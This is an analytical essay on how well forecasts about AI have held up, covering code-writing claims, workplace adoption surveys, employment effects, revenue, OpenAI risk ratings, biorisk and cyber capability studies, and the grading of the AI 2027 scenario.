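By contrast, respondents overestimated public concern. They predicted what percentage of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. The median forecast was 2%, and the result was about 0.6%, up from about 0.4% in late 2024. The forecast was 3.2 times the outcome, a larger relative error than for revenue, but the difference in percentage points was small. Epoch suspects that many people chose a round number such as 1% or 2%. Some of those who answered more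 than 5% expected job losses and worries about AI safety to alarm the public.

The question is also a poor measure of concern about AI. Someone who fears losing their job to AI might name unemployment as the biggest problem, and someone very worried about AI might be more worried about prices. Cotra would prefer to track where AI ranks among other issues, but knows of no regular poll that does so. In a poll of 1,000 people, the difference between 0.6% and 1% is four respondents, so a single month's result can easily mislead. Cotra's forecast for December 2026 is 2%, with a 60% range from 1% to 7%.

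### Will AI write 90% of the code?

Company leaders have made bolder predictions. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, that he thought AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in 12 months. Fortune (2025) reported that this could eliminate thousands of software jobs, though programmers would still have to specify what the code should do.

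The first half of his statement has a number and a deadline of September 2025 at the latest. It doesn't specify whose code he meant or what counts as writing it, and people have graded it under several interpretations.

The forecast is most naturally read as covering all code, everywhere. After the six months were up, The Information asked Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, how the prediction had held up, and Claude gave it an F. That grade is not very informative, because a chatbot has no special knowledge of how much code people write. An expert quoted in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* called the forecast "a fantastic dud".

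A more charitable reading of the prediction counts only Anthropic's code. Redwood Research used this reading in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, about seven months after the prediction. Several articles were then quoting Amodei as saying that the company had reached 90%, which Redwood Research doubted. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. If the share had already passed 90%, the company would probably have said so.

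A third approach is to give some credit to forecasts that come true late. In March 2026, a year after Amodei spoke, Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) judged that AI might well be generating 90% or more of new lines of code. This is a blogger's guess without data. Even if it is correct, Amodei's forecast may have been about six months too early, which is a miss under any scoring rule, though it would not make the forecast worthless.

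AI's share of code also depends on how it is counted. Suppose an AI system writes 900 lines and an engineer writes 100, then deletes 600 of the AI's lines. AI wrote 90% of all the lines but 75% of those that remain. Nobody can count all the world's code, so a checkable version of the forecast would have named one company and one way of counting.

### How many people use AI at work?

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel what share of US work hours would involve help from generative AI. The panel's median forecasts were 4% for 2025, 8% for 2027 and 18% for 2030, as reproduced in Manifold Markets' *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2027?*

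The answer will come from a quarterly survey of American workers, or a similar study. *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025) describes the survey's first round, in August 2024, as the first nationally representative US survey of generative AI adoption. The latest results, in The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, put the share of work hours assisted by generative AI at 4.1% in late 2024 and 6.3% by the second quarter of 2026.

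If the share keeps rising by the same number of points a year, it will be a little over 8% at the end of 2027 and about 12% at the end of 2030. If it keeps growing by the same percentage, roughly 30% a year, it will be about 9% at the end of 2027 and 20% at the end of 2030. The experts' forecast for 2027 therefore looks good, but two errors roughly cancelled out. The 2% starting figure they saw was too low, as the researchers later revised it to 4.1%, and they expected too much growth. They thought the share would quadruple by 2027, which would have meant 16% from the revised figure.

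Workers' estimates of the time AI saved them rose from 1.6% of work hours to 2.2%, a smaller increase than the increase in use. The estimated saving per assisted hour fell from about 0.39 hours to 0.35, although the models improved enormously over the period. METR's trials give good reason to doubt such self-reports, but they suggest that the extra savings came from more use rather than larger savings per assisted hour.

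Surveys of firms disagree far more. The US Census Bureau used to ask firms whether they had used AI "in producing goods and services" in the past two weeks. In November 2025, Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* estimated from the answers that the employment-weighted share of firms using AI had fallen by one percentage point to 11%. But a firm whose staff used a chatbot only for marketing or accounts could have correctly answered no. The bureau has since widened the question to cover any business function. When the wording stayed the same, the share of firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok published in August 2026.

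Other surveys count more kinds of AI use, or ask people who are more likely to use AI. @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない?* (2026) describes a study by the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) of about 6,000 executives in four countries. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) covers a survey of business owners who had completed a Goldman Sachs training programme.

| Survey | Who answered | What counted as use | Share using AI |
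|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, old question, November 2025 | US firms, weighted by employment | Producing goods and services, past two weeks | 11% |
| Census Bureau, 2026 | US firms | Any business function, past two weeks | 22% |
| Bick and colleagues, second quarter of 2026 | Employed US adults | Generative AI for work, past week | 39% |
| NBER, winter 2025–26 | Executives of US firms | Any of several AI technologies | 78% |
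| Goldman Sachs, August 2026 | Owners from its programme | Any use in the business | 86% |

A 2024 forecast that half of US firms would be using AI by 2026 would be correct according to the last two rows but not according to the Census figures. Firms also differ in how deeply they use AI, and only 15% of the Goldman Sachs group had fully integrated it into their core operations.

The change of question could easily mislead forecasters. If the old Census figures are joined to the new ones, adoption appears to jump within weeks, but most of that jump came from the new wording.

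### Forecasts of employment

The expert panel's median forecast was that US white-collar jobs would grow by 2% between January 2025 and the end of 2030, compared with 6.8% if the recent linear trend continued. A quarter of the experts expected a loss of more than 4%. On Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub*, the median forecast is that total US employment will rise 1% by 2027, then fall to 0.5% below its starting level by 2030 and 4% below by 2035.

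Some company leaders expect much worse. In May 2025, Amodei warned of 10–20% unemployment within one to five years. In August 2025, an X user wrote that AI and robots would replace all jobs by 2030, and Elon Musk replied that the estimate was about right.

Official statistics will show whether the panel's forecast was right, but not whether AI was responsible. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that it didn't ask for AI's causal effect, so an expert could have predicted slow growth because they expected a recession. The size of the shortfall also depends on the trend used for comparison. White-collar employment grew by 1.61% in the year to May 2024, and six years at that rate would give growth of 10%, not 6.8%.

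The executives in the NBER study estimated AI's own effect on employment. More than 90% of firms reported none from 2023 to 2025. For 2026 to 2028, executives expected AI to cut employment by 0.7% on average, or 1.2% in the United States, while American employees who answered the same question expected it to add 0.5%. No statistic will show who is right, because a cut of 1.2% over three years is 0.4% a year, a quarter of one year's normal growth in white-collar jobs, and an ordinary slowdown could easily hide it. The researchers could ask the executives again in 2028, but they would then be checking one set of opinions against another.

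Forecasts that depend on the pace of AI have the same weakness. HCAMag reports forecasts from economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues for the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, which was 62.6% in 2025. If AI progress is rapid, their 10th to 90th percentile range for 2030 is 54.7% to 62.3%, so a share almost unchanged from 2025 would be compatible with rapid progress. For 2050, they expect 55.0% with rapid progress and 59.2% with slow progress, so much of the fall they expect doesn't depend on rapid progress.

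### Has AI already cost young people jobs?

Researchers try to isolate AI's effect by comparing groups of workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in 2025 that entry-level hiring had fallen significantly in the occupations most exposed to AI. In an August 2026 update, *No Widespread Displacement*, they estimated that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers.

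Other evidence points to smaller effects. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* cites three studies from 2025 that found little effect on overall employment. Ivanova (2025), in *Study looking at AI chatbots in 7,000 workplaces finds ‘no significant impact’*, reports on research that found no significant change in earnings or recorded hours in any occupation. In the Goldman Sachs survey, 84% of owners who used AI said it had not changed their workforce, while 6% had cut staff because of it and 5% had added some.

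These results can all be true, because a comparison between two groups counts each move between them twice, once as a loss and once as a gain. If two occupations each have 100 young workers, and AI eliminates five jobs in the first but those five people find work in the second, the first will have 95 young workers and the second 105. Employment in the exposed occupation is then almost 10% below that in the other, even though nobody is out of work.

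The comparison also assumes that employment in the two groups would have changed at the same rate without AI. Exposed jobs include many in software, where firms hired heavily when borrowing was cheap and cut back when it became expensive. If that alone would have lowered young workers' employment by 8% relative to their peers, AI would account for a little over half of the 19% gap. Nobody can observe what would have happened without AI, so researchers who make different assumptions about it can reach different estimates of AI's effect from the same payroll records.

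Wage data don't settle the dispute over causes. If employers want fewer young workers, their pay should face downward pressure, but *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* notes that wages rose for the affected workers in the 2025 study. This could mean that fewer people were seeking these jobs, but average pay can also rise because firms stop hiring the lowest-paid recruits.

Forecasters can ask about total employment in an occupation, which gives a clear answer but little information about AI's effect. They can learn more by asking about the employment gap between young workers in AI-exposed jobs and other young workers, but they have to specify the data, the list of exposed jobs and the method in advance, and the question still resolves to one research team's estimate.

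### Is revenue a good measure of AI's effect?

Revenue avoids some of these problems. Customers pay for a product only if they think it is worth the price, and most can cancel if it isn't. New revenue figures also come out often, and revenue has no upper limit. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* uses revenue, time horizon and uplift as three ways to estimate when AI will automate coding, and finds that all three give similar dates. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has argued that models are becoming more impressive at the rate people with short timelines predict, but more useful at the slower rate predicted by people with long timelines. Epoch thinks the survey results largely support him, though revenue may be an exception.

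Revenue measures what customers spend, which can differ widely from what they gain. A company may buy AI tools because its rivals have them, and find out a year later whether they helped. Price changes can also make revenue overstate or understate growth in use. If the price of a task halves and customers buy twice as many, revenue stays flat while use doubles. Revenue for three companies can also grow because they take customers from others.

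The data on work hours make the revenue boom look less like a sudden change in most people's jobs. The three companies' annualized revenue rose 4.8-fold in 2025, while the share of US work hours with AI help was growing by only about 30% a year. Much of the new revenue must have come from heavier use by existing customers, use outside work, or customers abroad. Revenue of $30.4 billion is also only about 0.1% of annual US output, so it could grow very fast for several years before its effect showed up in national statistics.

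### Harder to forecast, or harder to measure?

Epoch suggests that respondents did worse on real-world effects partly because they had less good data to extrapolate from. The outdated revenue figure and the revised figure for work hours both support this. But correcting the revenue figure removes only about half the error, and the poll on public concern had a reasonable starting figure, so poor data can't be the whole explanation.

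Measured in time, the revenue miss was also about as large as the worst benchmark miss. At a steady rate of growth, annualized revenue would have passed the median forecast of $16 billion in early August 2025, about five months before the deadline. If the best Cybench score rose in a straight line from the survey's starting figure of 35% to the final 82%, it passed the median forecast of 62% about five months early. The revenue miss looks worse because revenue can grow without limit, whereas a benchmark score can't exceed 100%.

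One revenue figure from one unusual year can't show that economic outcomes are harder to predict in general. Employment presents a different problem, because the official counts are good but don't show how much of any change came from AI. Better forecasters can't solve that problem, but trials that introduce AI in some workplaces and delay it in others could. Those trials would measure the effect on the workplaces involved but miss the jobs that people lose or find elsewhere.

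## Can a forecast of dangerous abilities be turned into a forecast of harm?

Official statistics measure how many people have jobs, though not how much of a change AI caused. Forecasts about dangerous uses of AI often can't be scored against a similar measure, because the harms people fear most are rare and may never happen. Forecasters therefore tend to predict something easier to observe, such as a model's score on a test of hacking or virology, or whether its developer will declare that it has reached a certain level of risk.

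Test scores can rise a long way without the developer declaring that its models have reached a higher risk level. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27% on a hacking exercise in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. By December, OpenAI still hadn't rated any model "High" for cybersecurity risk, its second-highest level.

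A developer can also assign a risk level without showing that the model has the dangerous ability. OpenAI rated its ChatGPT Agent "High" for biological risk in July 2025. According to Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, the company added safeguards to that system and to GPT-5 because it couldn't rule out that they would help someone make a biological weapon.

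Harm can also occur without a declaration. *AI in 2025* (Gleave, 2025) lists AI-assisted crime among the harms that became more visible that year, before OpenAI had rated any model "High" for cybersecurity. A fraudster needs only an ordinary chatbot to write convincing messages. And a model with a dangerous ability may cause no harm if safeguards hold or nobody with access wants to misuse it.

### The survey questions on OpenAI's risk levels

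The AI Digest survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings in four areas by the end of 2025. The ratings described what models could do before the company added safeguards. Epoch AI reports the median forecasts and the resolutions, which are enough to calculate the Brier scores.

| Rating that OpenAI would have to report | Median probability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity: Medium or higher | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
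| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear: High or higher | 30% | Yes | 0.49 |
| Persuasion: High or higher | 40% | None, as OpenAI removed the category | n/a |
| Model autonomy: Medium or higher | 65% | Yes | 0.12 |

The average Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 that anyone would get by answering 50% every time. Most of the error comes from the second question, which also nearly went unresolved. In April 2025 OpenAI replaced its rating system with one that covers biological and chemical risk, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Two of its models had already reached "Medium" for cybersecurity and autonomy under the old system, but Binksmith and colleagues wrote in May that they expected to resolve the question as ambiguous because OpenAI now tracked those risks differently. If they had, the average would have been 0.14, and the crowd would have done better than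 answering 50% every time.

Under the old definition, a model reached "High" if it helped an expert develop a new kind of threat, or if it helped someone with basic training in a relevant field create a threat. Many respondents doubted that models would come up with anything truly new, and Epoch thinks they were right. But it thinks they were wrong to doubt that models could meaningfully help non-experts, since GPT-5.2 seems to have met that standard.

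It is less certain that respondents misjudged the models, because a company's own declaration is a weak measure of ability. OpenAI defines the levels, chooses the tests, decides what to publish and can drop a category. Some respondents expected it to play down risks to avoid scrutiny, but a cautious company may do the opposite. In December 2025 OpenAI said it was planning as though each new model could reach "High" for cybersecurity. Someone who predicted the models' abilities perfectly could still have scored worse than someone who better predicted how cautious OpenAI would be.

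The organisers seem to have moved away from such questions, since AI Futures Project doesn't list risk levels among the topics of the 2026 survey.

### A virology test passed years early

Some forecasters have tried to link a test result directly to harm. In the 2025 study *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records, to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. It then asked how their estimates would change if AI systems gained various abilities, and reported the median expert's answers.

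| Assumption | Chance of such an epidemic in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

The troubleshooting test is the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about problems in virology experiments. Most participants thought AI wouldn't match the best of five teams of virologists on it until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025, so most of the forecasts were at least five years too late. Part of the error may have come from participants not knowing how well the virologists performed. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the study itself, reports that the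 researchers measured this only after they had seen the forecasts.

A later survey suggests that experts did not raise their estimate of the annual risk fivefold, to 1.5%, once the test was passed. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people a similar question after the o3 result. The median was again 0.3%, even though their definition was slightly wider and included any outbreak that caused $1 trillion in damage. The experts in the earlier study may have pictured a much more capable AI system passing the test. The two surveys were also separate, and some respondents may not have heard about o3.

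### What happened in the laboratory

Parry and colleagues were mainly interested in a randomized trial, which came closer to measuring real misuse than a written test does. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that model the work of producing a virus. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use leading AI models with some safety filters off. The main outcome was the share who completed all three core tasks.

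| | Internet only | Internet and AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, all 77 respondents | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Median forecast, 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Median forecast, 17 virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

Superforecasters' forecasts came closest to the two success rates and virologists' were furthest away, with those of the 30 biosecurity experts in between. However, the groups are small and the differences between them aren't statistically significant. Virologists overestimated novices' success in general, but their two median forecasts imply a smaller relative effect of AI than any other group's.

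The trial shows clearly that the forecast success rates were too high. Four of the 77 people with AI finished the core tasks, which is consistent with a true rate of roughly 1% to 13%, far below the forecast 27%. The trial provides much weaker evidence about the effect of AI. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes the 2.3 implied by the median forecasts. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

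Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in the study and estimated that AI raised the success rate on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. The AI group also got further through the work, and had more people succeed than the other group at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

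AI seems to help more with planning than with carrying out the plan. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. In the trial, where people had to do the work by hand, both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

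The trial can't show what later models would do. It ended on 22 August 2025, about two weeks after participants got access to GPT-5. Hong and colleagues warn against using it to estimate the worst case, since both the models and people's skill in using them will improve. Participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for the models to examine. But participants were also given a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, which a real attacker would have difficulty getting.

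The two sets of biology forecasts were wrong in opposite directions. People expected AI to take years longer than it did to pass the virology test, but they expected it to be more useful in the laboratory than it was. Someone who had foreseen the test result and used it to predict how much AI would help novices in practice could easily have overestimated that help even more.

### From the laboratory to an epidemic

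Even a large effect in a laboratory would lead to an epidemic only after several more steps. In 2024, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* argued that the available evidence didn't support popular fears about AI and biological weapons, and that researchers should study the whole chain, including access to materials and facilities, instead of relying on tests of models.

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) built such a chain for attacks by individuals or very small groups. Its six parameters are the number of people of each type, the share who could make a virus, the share who would get past other obstacles, the share who would try in a given year, how often an attack would grow into an epidemic, and how many people would die. He then supposed that a trial had found AI enabling a further 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex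 as influenza, and that AI could also help plan an attack.

| | Annual chance of an epidemic, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Righetti's estimate | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) |
| Median of 11 reviewers | 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) | 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) |

The "after" column takes the AI system's abilities as given, but Righetti's 90% range still spans a factor of almost 90. Even a perfect forecast of the laboratory result would not narrow that range. Much of the uncertainty is about people rather than AI. Righetti estimates that about 0.03 per million graduates would try to make a virus in a given year, and no test of a model can check that number.

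Parry and colleagues got a smaller increase when they asked respondents to imagine a repeat of the trial in which 25% of the AI group and 5% of the others succeeded. The median estimate of outbreak risk slightly more than doubled, from 0.3% to 0.7%, while Righetti's estimate rose about sevenfold. The two results don't contradict each other, because Righetti's scenario is more demanding and involves a complete virus and help with planning. But anyone converting a trial result into a risk has to choose between conversion rates that nobody has been able to test.

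The actual result changed opinions only slightly. Of the 65 people who answered again after learning it, 26 lowered their estimate of outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The 15 people who had forecast the trial best went from 0.18% to 0.10%. Their lower estimates may be better, but accuracy on one trial is weak evidence that they can judge the chance of an epidemic.

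### Hacking tests and real attacks

For cybersecurity, AISI measures time horizons much as METR does for software, using tasks in which a model must find and exploit weaknesses in a computer system. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, but by February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. AISI gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 a horizon of 16 minutes at an 80% success rate. After a year, that horizon would grow to about 45 minutes at the slower rate and 94 minutes at the faster one.

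AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the next two leading models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded both trends. AISI says its fitted curve isn't a prediction, but anyone who had used either curve as a forecast would have underestimated these models. It is hard to tell by how much, because the suite has only six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. AISI also limits how much text a model can process on each task. Without that limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a horizon.

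AISI also tests models on two simulated company networks. A later version of Mythos Preview took over one of them in six of ten attempts and the other, which no model had completed before, in three of ten. These networks have no active defences, and the model starts with access to them. AISI therefore says its results don't show how well such abilities would work against real, defended systems.

The AI Digest survey asked about Cybench scores and OpenAI's cybersecurity rating, but not about attacks or losses. A question about losses would need a data source, such as insurers' payments, and a rule for deciding when AI had contributed. Victims don't always report attacks, and investigators may be unable to tell whether the attacker used AI. Losses could fall as models improve, since defenders can use the same models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers exploit them. A forecaster could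 then predict the time horizon correctly and still be wrong about whether losses would rise or fall.

### Why rare harms give scorers so little

Suppose one forecaster puts the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3% and another at 1.5%. After a year without one, their Brier scores are 0.000009 and 0.000225. Both look superb, and the difference is far too small to matter in an average with other questions. The quiet year is slightly more likely if the first forecaster is right, by a factor of 0.997/0.985, or about 1.012. For the evidence to favour 0.3% by 20 to 1, the number of quiet years $n$ must satisfy

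$$\left(\frac{0.997}{0.985}\right)^n = 20$$

which gives about 247 years, assuming that the risk stays constant. A single epidemic would favour the higher forecast by 5 to 1, provided that investigators could agree that people had caused it.

Righetti mentions a 2005 survey in which experts gave a 50% chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years. A 50% forecast gets the same Brier score whether or not the attack happens, so we can't tell from that score alone whether the experts had any insight.

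Warnings can also change the outcome. If governments and AI companies respond to a forecast of 1.25% by adopting the safeguards in the institute's study, the relevant forecast becomes 0.4%. A scorer would have to establish which safeguards were in force and then wait for an event that probably won't happen either way.

### Measures between a test and a catastrophe

Forecasters can get more feedback by predicting outcomes that are closer to harm than a test score but more common than a disaster. One option is to repeat the laboratory trial. After learning the first result, Parry and colleagues' respondents predicted that 7% of the AI group would succeed in a repeat in 2026, and 11% in 2030. In a group of 77, that is about five people versus eight, a difference luck could easily produce. A useful repeat would need many more participants, or questions about how many steps people complete, since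 far more people get partway than finish.

AISI is developing cybersecurity test networks with active defences. Success against those would be better evidence about real attacks than the present results, and organisers could write a forecast question about it as precisely as one about a benchmark. Questions about smaller harms, such as the number of confirmed break-ins in which an AI system carried out most of the attack, would resolve more often than questions about catastrophes. The counting rule would have to stay the same from year to year, because otherwise better detection could raise the count even if break-ins had not increased.

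Such questions would show who is good at forecasting the steps, but they would not test the links between the steps. Suppose a repeat trial finds that 25% of novices succeed with AI and 5% without it. Scorers could tell that same day that the 7% forecast was much too low, but they could not check whether the risk of an outbreak had doubled, as respondents said it would, risen sevenfold, or not changed at all.

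## How are scenarios such as AI 2027 graded?

Scenario forecasts include such links because their writers predict a series of steps and how each leads to the next. The best-known example, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), was published on 3 April 2025 and tells a story with dated events that ends with AI far beyond human ability. Enough of those dates have passed for its authors and others to start grading it.

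### What AI 2027 predicted

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional company that stands for whichever AI developer is leading. The table summarises the periods that are over or nearly over, based on the text that the user Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum.

| Period | Main predictions |
|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | Companies advertise AI agents as personal assistants, but the agents are unreliable and few people use them. Coding agents begin to change programmers' work. |
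| Late 2025 | OpenBrain builds the largest data centres ever and trains Agent-1, a model that is especially good at helping with AI research. Its rivals are 3–9 months behind. |
| Early 2026 | With AI's help, OpenBrain improves its algorithms 50% faster than it could without it. |
| Mid-2026 | The Chinese government begins to nationalise AI research and directs most new chips to a single site. |
| Late 2026 | OpenBrain releases a model ten times cheaper than Agent-1. The job market for junior programmers is in turmoil, the stock market has risen 30% in a year, and 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington. |

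During 2027, the scenario's AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to outperforming people at every task. AI 2027 describes its forecasts up to the end of 2026 as much better grounded than the rest, because they mostly extend straight lines through past data. After that, AI speeds up its own development, and AI 2027 says events could plausibly go up to five times slower or faster than in the story.

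Kokotajlo and colleagues thought 2027 was the single most likely year (the *mode*) for superhuman AI to arrive, but their medians were somewhat later. Many readers mistook the title for a prediction that it would arrive in 2027. Suppose someone gives such AI an 8% chance of arriving in 2026, 18% in 2027, 14% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, with the other 50% spread over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is the end of 2029, and the chance of arrival after 2027 is 74%.

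A scenario's grade depends on whether events are compared with its timeline or with its authors' own forecasts. In AI 2027, a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do an AI company's programming much faster and more cheaply than its best engineers, arrives in March 2027. According to AI Futures Project, the median forecast of Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's authors, was 2030. Events moving at a steady 35–40% of the scenario's pace would have matched that median. A pace of 65% would therefore be slower than the scenario but faster than Lifland's median forecast.

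### How the pace multiplier works

The authors' organisation graded the 2025 predictions in February 2026. In AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), each numerical prediction gets a *pace multiplier*. A value of 1 means that reality is moving as fast as the scenario, and 0.5 means half as fast. A natural way to calculate it is

$$m = \frac{t_{\text{scenario}} - t_0}{t_{\text{actual}} - t_0}$$

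Here $t_0$ is the start of the scenario, $t_{\text{scenario}}$ is when the scenario reaches a given level, and $t_{\text{actual}}$ is when the world reaches the same level.

The value of the leading AI company is one example. OpenAI was worth $300 billion when AI 2027 came out. In the scenario, the leading company reached $500 billion in June 2025, two to three months after publication. OpenAI reached that value in October, about six months after publication. Depending on the exact days, the multiplier is between 0.28 and 0.49, and the project's own figure was 0.44.

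Valuations are awkward to grade because they change mainly when a company raises money or its staff sell shares. A grader who checked in September would have found no progress. If the valuation was still $500 billion at the end of December, a grader checking then would have found that the company had taken nine months to reach the level the scenario predicted for June, about 0.27 times the predicted pace. Grading by the date a company first reached a valuation gives a higher pace than checking its valuation on a fixed date.

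If the world hasn't yet reached the predicted level, a grader has to estimate how much of the predicted progress has happened. AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%, from Claude Opus 4.1. By linear interpolation, the score rose 2.5 of the predicted 13 points, or 19% of the way.

Faulty problems in the test may explain some of this shortfall. The starting figure of 72% may also have been too high, since it is probably OpenAI's best-of-five result for o3, which the AI Digest survey didn't count. If so, single-attempt scores had to rise more than the scenario implied.

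### The grades for 2025

The February grading covered the period up to the end of 2025. The table's figures come from the project, except for the 0.19 above and the revenue value, which are calculated here. The project averaged revenue and valuation to get 0.80, so with valuation at 0.44, revenue must have been about 1.16.

| Measure | In the scenario | In reality | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% | 0.19 |
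| 80% time horizon | Depends on the reference curve | METR's measurements | 1.04 or 0.66 |
| Leading company's annualized revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion | 1.16 |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June | $500 billion in October | 0.44 |
| Compute | Seven separate predictions | Mostly on schedule | Not a single figure |
| Uplift in AI research | Rising through the year | About the level the authors had assumed for its start | 0.17 |

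The time horizon has two grades because progress was compared with two curves. The graph originally shared with the scenario contained an error, and progress was at 0.66 times the pace of its curve. The authors then picked a central simulation from those behind AI 2027 in which the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. Progress was slightly ahead of that simulation's curve, at 1.04 times its pace.

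The second curve is a fairer test of what the authors' model implied, but readers in April 2025 saw the first one. The problem is larger for 2026. The central simulation reaches an 80% time horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of the year. A path that the authors later built by hand in a newer model, also to match AI 2027's speed, reaches about a working year, or 2,000 hours, which is nearly 17 times as long. METR's record in May was 3 hours 6 minutes, so the horizon would have to double about every six weeks to reach even the lower target by the end of December.

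The evidence on compute is mostly indirect. AI Futures Project thinks that nobody had done a training run much larger than that of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, but it is very unsure because companies no longer disclose these figures. In the scenario, the data centres being built in late 2025 would allow a training run a thousand times the size of GPT-4's.

### How the average depends on the weights

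The project's headline figure was 65%, but weighting its grades differently can give a quite different total. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about compute, so compute makes up almost half of the average if each prediction counts equally, and much less if each category does.

The way predictions are weighted can change the overall score. Suppose the seven compute predictions average 0.95 and the other eight average 0.575. If all 15 predictions count equally, the overall score is 0.75. If compute is instead one of five equally weighted categories, and the other four also average 0.575, the score is 0.65.

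The last column in the next table shows when a superhuman coder would arrive if the pace stayed constant, starting from the scenario's date of March 2027.

| Method | Pace | Superhuman coder |
|---|---|---|
| By category, lowest result | 58% | Summer 2028 |
| By category, highest result | 66% | Early 2028 |
| By prediction, mean | 75% | Autumn 2027 |
| By prediction, median | 84% | Summer 2027 |

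The choice of average alone moves the date by about a year. The project prefers the categories because it is most uncertain about how capable AI systems will be for a given amount of compute, and it can track capability directly. This is reasonable, and it led to the less favorable number. But a weighting is most convincing when a scenario's writers choose it before they know the results.

A single multiplier can also mislead readers into thinking that the world is following the scenario at a uniformly slower speed, when the individual grades run from 0.17 to 1.16. In the scenario, revenue grows because AI becomes more capable, but in 2025 revenue was ahead of schedule while a coding benchmark and the estimated uplift were far behind. One reader, commenting on AI Futures Project's post, concluded that businesses were adopting AI faster than it was improving. Alternatively, the benchmark and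 uplift figures may have been poor measures of what customers were paying for.

Stretching the scenario's whole timeline by a constant factor is risky for the same reason. At 65% of the pace, the rise from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, instead of during 2027. The project expects compute and research staff to grow more slowly in later years, so its adjusted estimate is mid-2028 to mid-2030.

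### What does 17% mean?

The lowest grade, for uplift, was disputed. One blogger argued that uplift was the most important part of the forecast, because the later chapters depend on AI speeding up AI research. On his reading, uplift was only 17% of what AI 2027 predicted, and the 65% mainly reflected things like benchmark scores and data centres.

Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that the figure was low mainly because they had since lowered their estimate of the starting point. They wrote AI 2027 before METR published its developer trial, and at the time they believed AI was speeding up research more than they now think it was. They estimated that by the end of 2025 the speedup had reached roughly the level they had originally assumed for April.

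In an invented example, the authors believed in April that AI made research 1.3 times as fast, and predicted 1.6 times by December. They later learned that the true figure in April was 1.05, and estimated 1.35 for December. Uplift grew by 0.30, as predicted. But measured from the assumed starting point of 1.3, the increase is only 0.05, or 17% of what was expected.

So a grade of 17% for uplift means that in December the world was where the scenario had been after 17% of the time had passed, or about six weeks in. It doesn't mean that uplift grew at 17% of the predicted rate or reached 17% of the predicted level. In AI Futures Project's comment section, one of the authors suggested that grading this way arguably made the grade too harsh.

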